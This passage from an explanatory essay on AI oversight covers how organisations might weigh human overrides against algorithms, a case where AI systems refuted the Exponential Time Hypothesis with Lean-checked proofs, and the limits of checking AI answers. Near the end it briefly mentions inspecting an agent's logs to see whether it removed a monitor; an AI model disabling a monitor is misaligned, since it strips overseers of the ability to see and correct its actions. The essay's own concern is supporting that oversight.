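Another untested proposal is to score past overrides and give more say to people whose overrides have usually been right. The bail study suggests that such people exist, since an estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. But identifying them takes a long record. Someone whose overrides are no better than coin flips has a 25% chance of being right in at least 12 of 20, and a 3% chance of being right in at least 60 of 100. Among 50 people who are only guessing, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will be right in 15 or more of their first 20. The organisation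 should therefore choose people based on one set of cases and test them on another.

Scores are also fair only if each party gives its first answer independently. In *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021) drew on surveys of 49 screening units and 21 interviews with staff. They recommended that the two readers work without seeing each other's opinions, because this best shows how well each one performs.

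### A disagreement that a proof settled

For some questions, people can check the answer itself without deciding how far to trust anyone. They could do this in October 2026, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption in computer science that most experts believed.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of three statements about the variables to be true. Trying every combination of values takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a constant factor on average.

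About two years before the refutation, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down why he believed this. He published the note afterwards in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. His reason was that many people had tried and failed to find a much faster method, though he acknowledged that this wasn't mathematical evidence. He wished for a theorem that would support the belief more firmly.

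If an AI had simply announced that the hypothesis was false, experts could reasonably have doubted it. An expert who was 95% sure of the hypothesis and thought the AI was right about such questions 90% of the time should still have given the hypothesis a 68% chance of being true.

But the AIs produced proofs. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of one method on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI announced its own on October 26. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's method is at most a constant times

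n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. A reader doesn't have to trust the AI or even follow the argument, but does have to know that the formal statement means what it should. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker limit on the running time that still refutes the hypothesis.

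This human check matters because a computer will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if the formal definition of running time left out some steps, the theorem could be true but irrelevant to the hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems earlier that month. About 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but at the time nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

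Experts changed their minds quickly. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that it was safe to consider the hypothesis false. By then, Anthropic's paper and simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were also available, so the case doesn't show that a computer check alone would have persuaded him. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification.

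The proof settled only the theorem itself. Fortnow points out that results that depended on the hypothesis may still be true, and that the new method doesn't help with some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. An overseer could accept the theorem and still rightly reject an AI's claim that the method would speed up their software.

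### Questions that no proof can settle

Few disagreements between an overseer and an AI can be settled without relying on the overseer's opinion. A computer can check a proof only if people have stated the claim precisely and agreed on the rules of inference. Nobody has such rules for deciding whether a summary is fair or whether an agent did what its user wanted.

Events can settle some disagreements, but often too late. If an overseer and an AI disagree about a policy's effects over 20 years, no one will know who was right until long after the decision. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from finding out. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

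People can still check parts of an answer. They can run a program on test cases, repeat a calculation or look in an agent's logs to see whether it removed a monitor. A long-term forecast may also imply something about next month, which they can compare with what happens. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking tool guaranteed that the text it quoted appeared on the web page, but warned workers that the page might be untrustworthy or irrelevant. Workers didn't have to wonder whether the AI had invented a quotation, but they still had to judge whether the quotation supported the claim.

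Such checks can also mislead if, as Recchia and colleagues suspected, people take support for one claim as support for the whole conclusion. An overseer who confirms nine accurate quotations may miss a tenth step that doesn't follow, so it makes sense to start with the step the disagreement depends on.

Organisations can also mix questions with known answers into overseers' ordinary work. The results would show how often the overseer and the AI are each right when they disagree, which organisations need to know to set a fixed weight or decide which cases to give to the AI. But the results would apply to the remaining questions only if those were similar, and the questions whose answers people can establish may well be easier.
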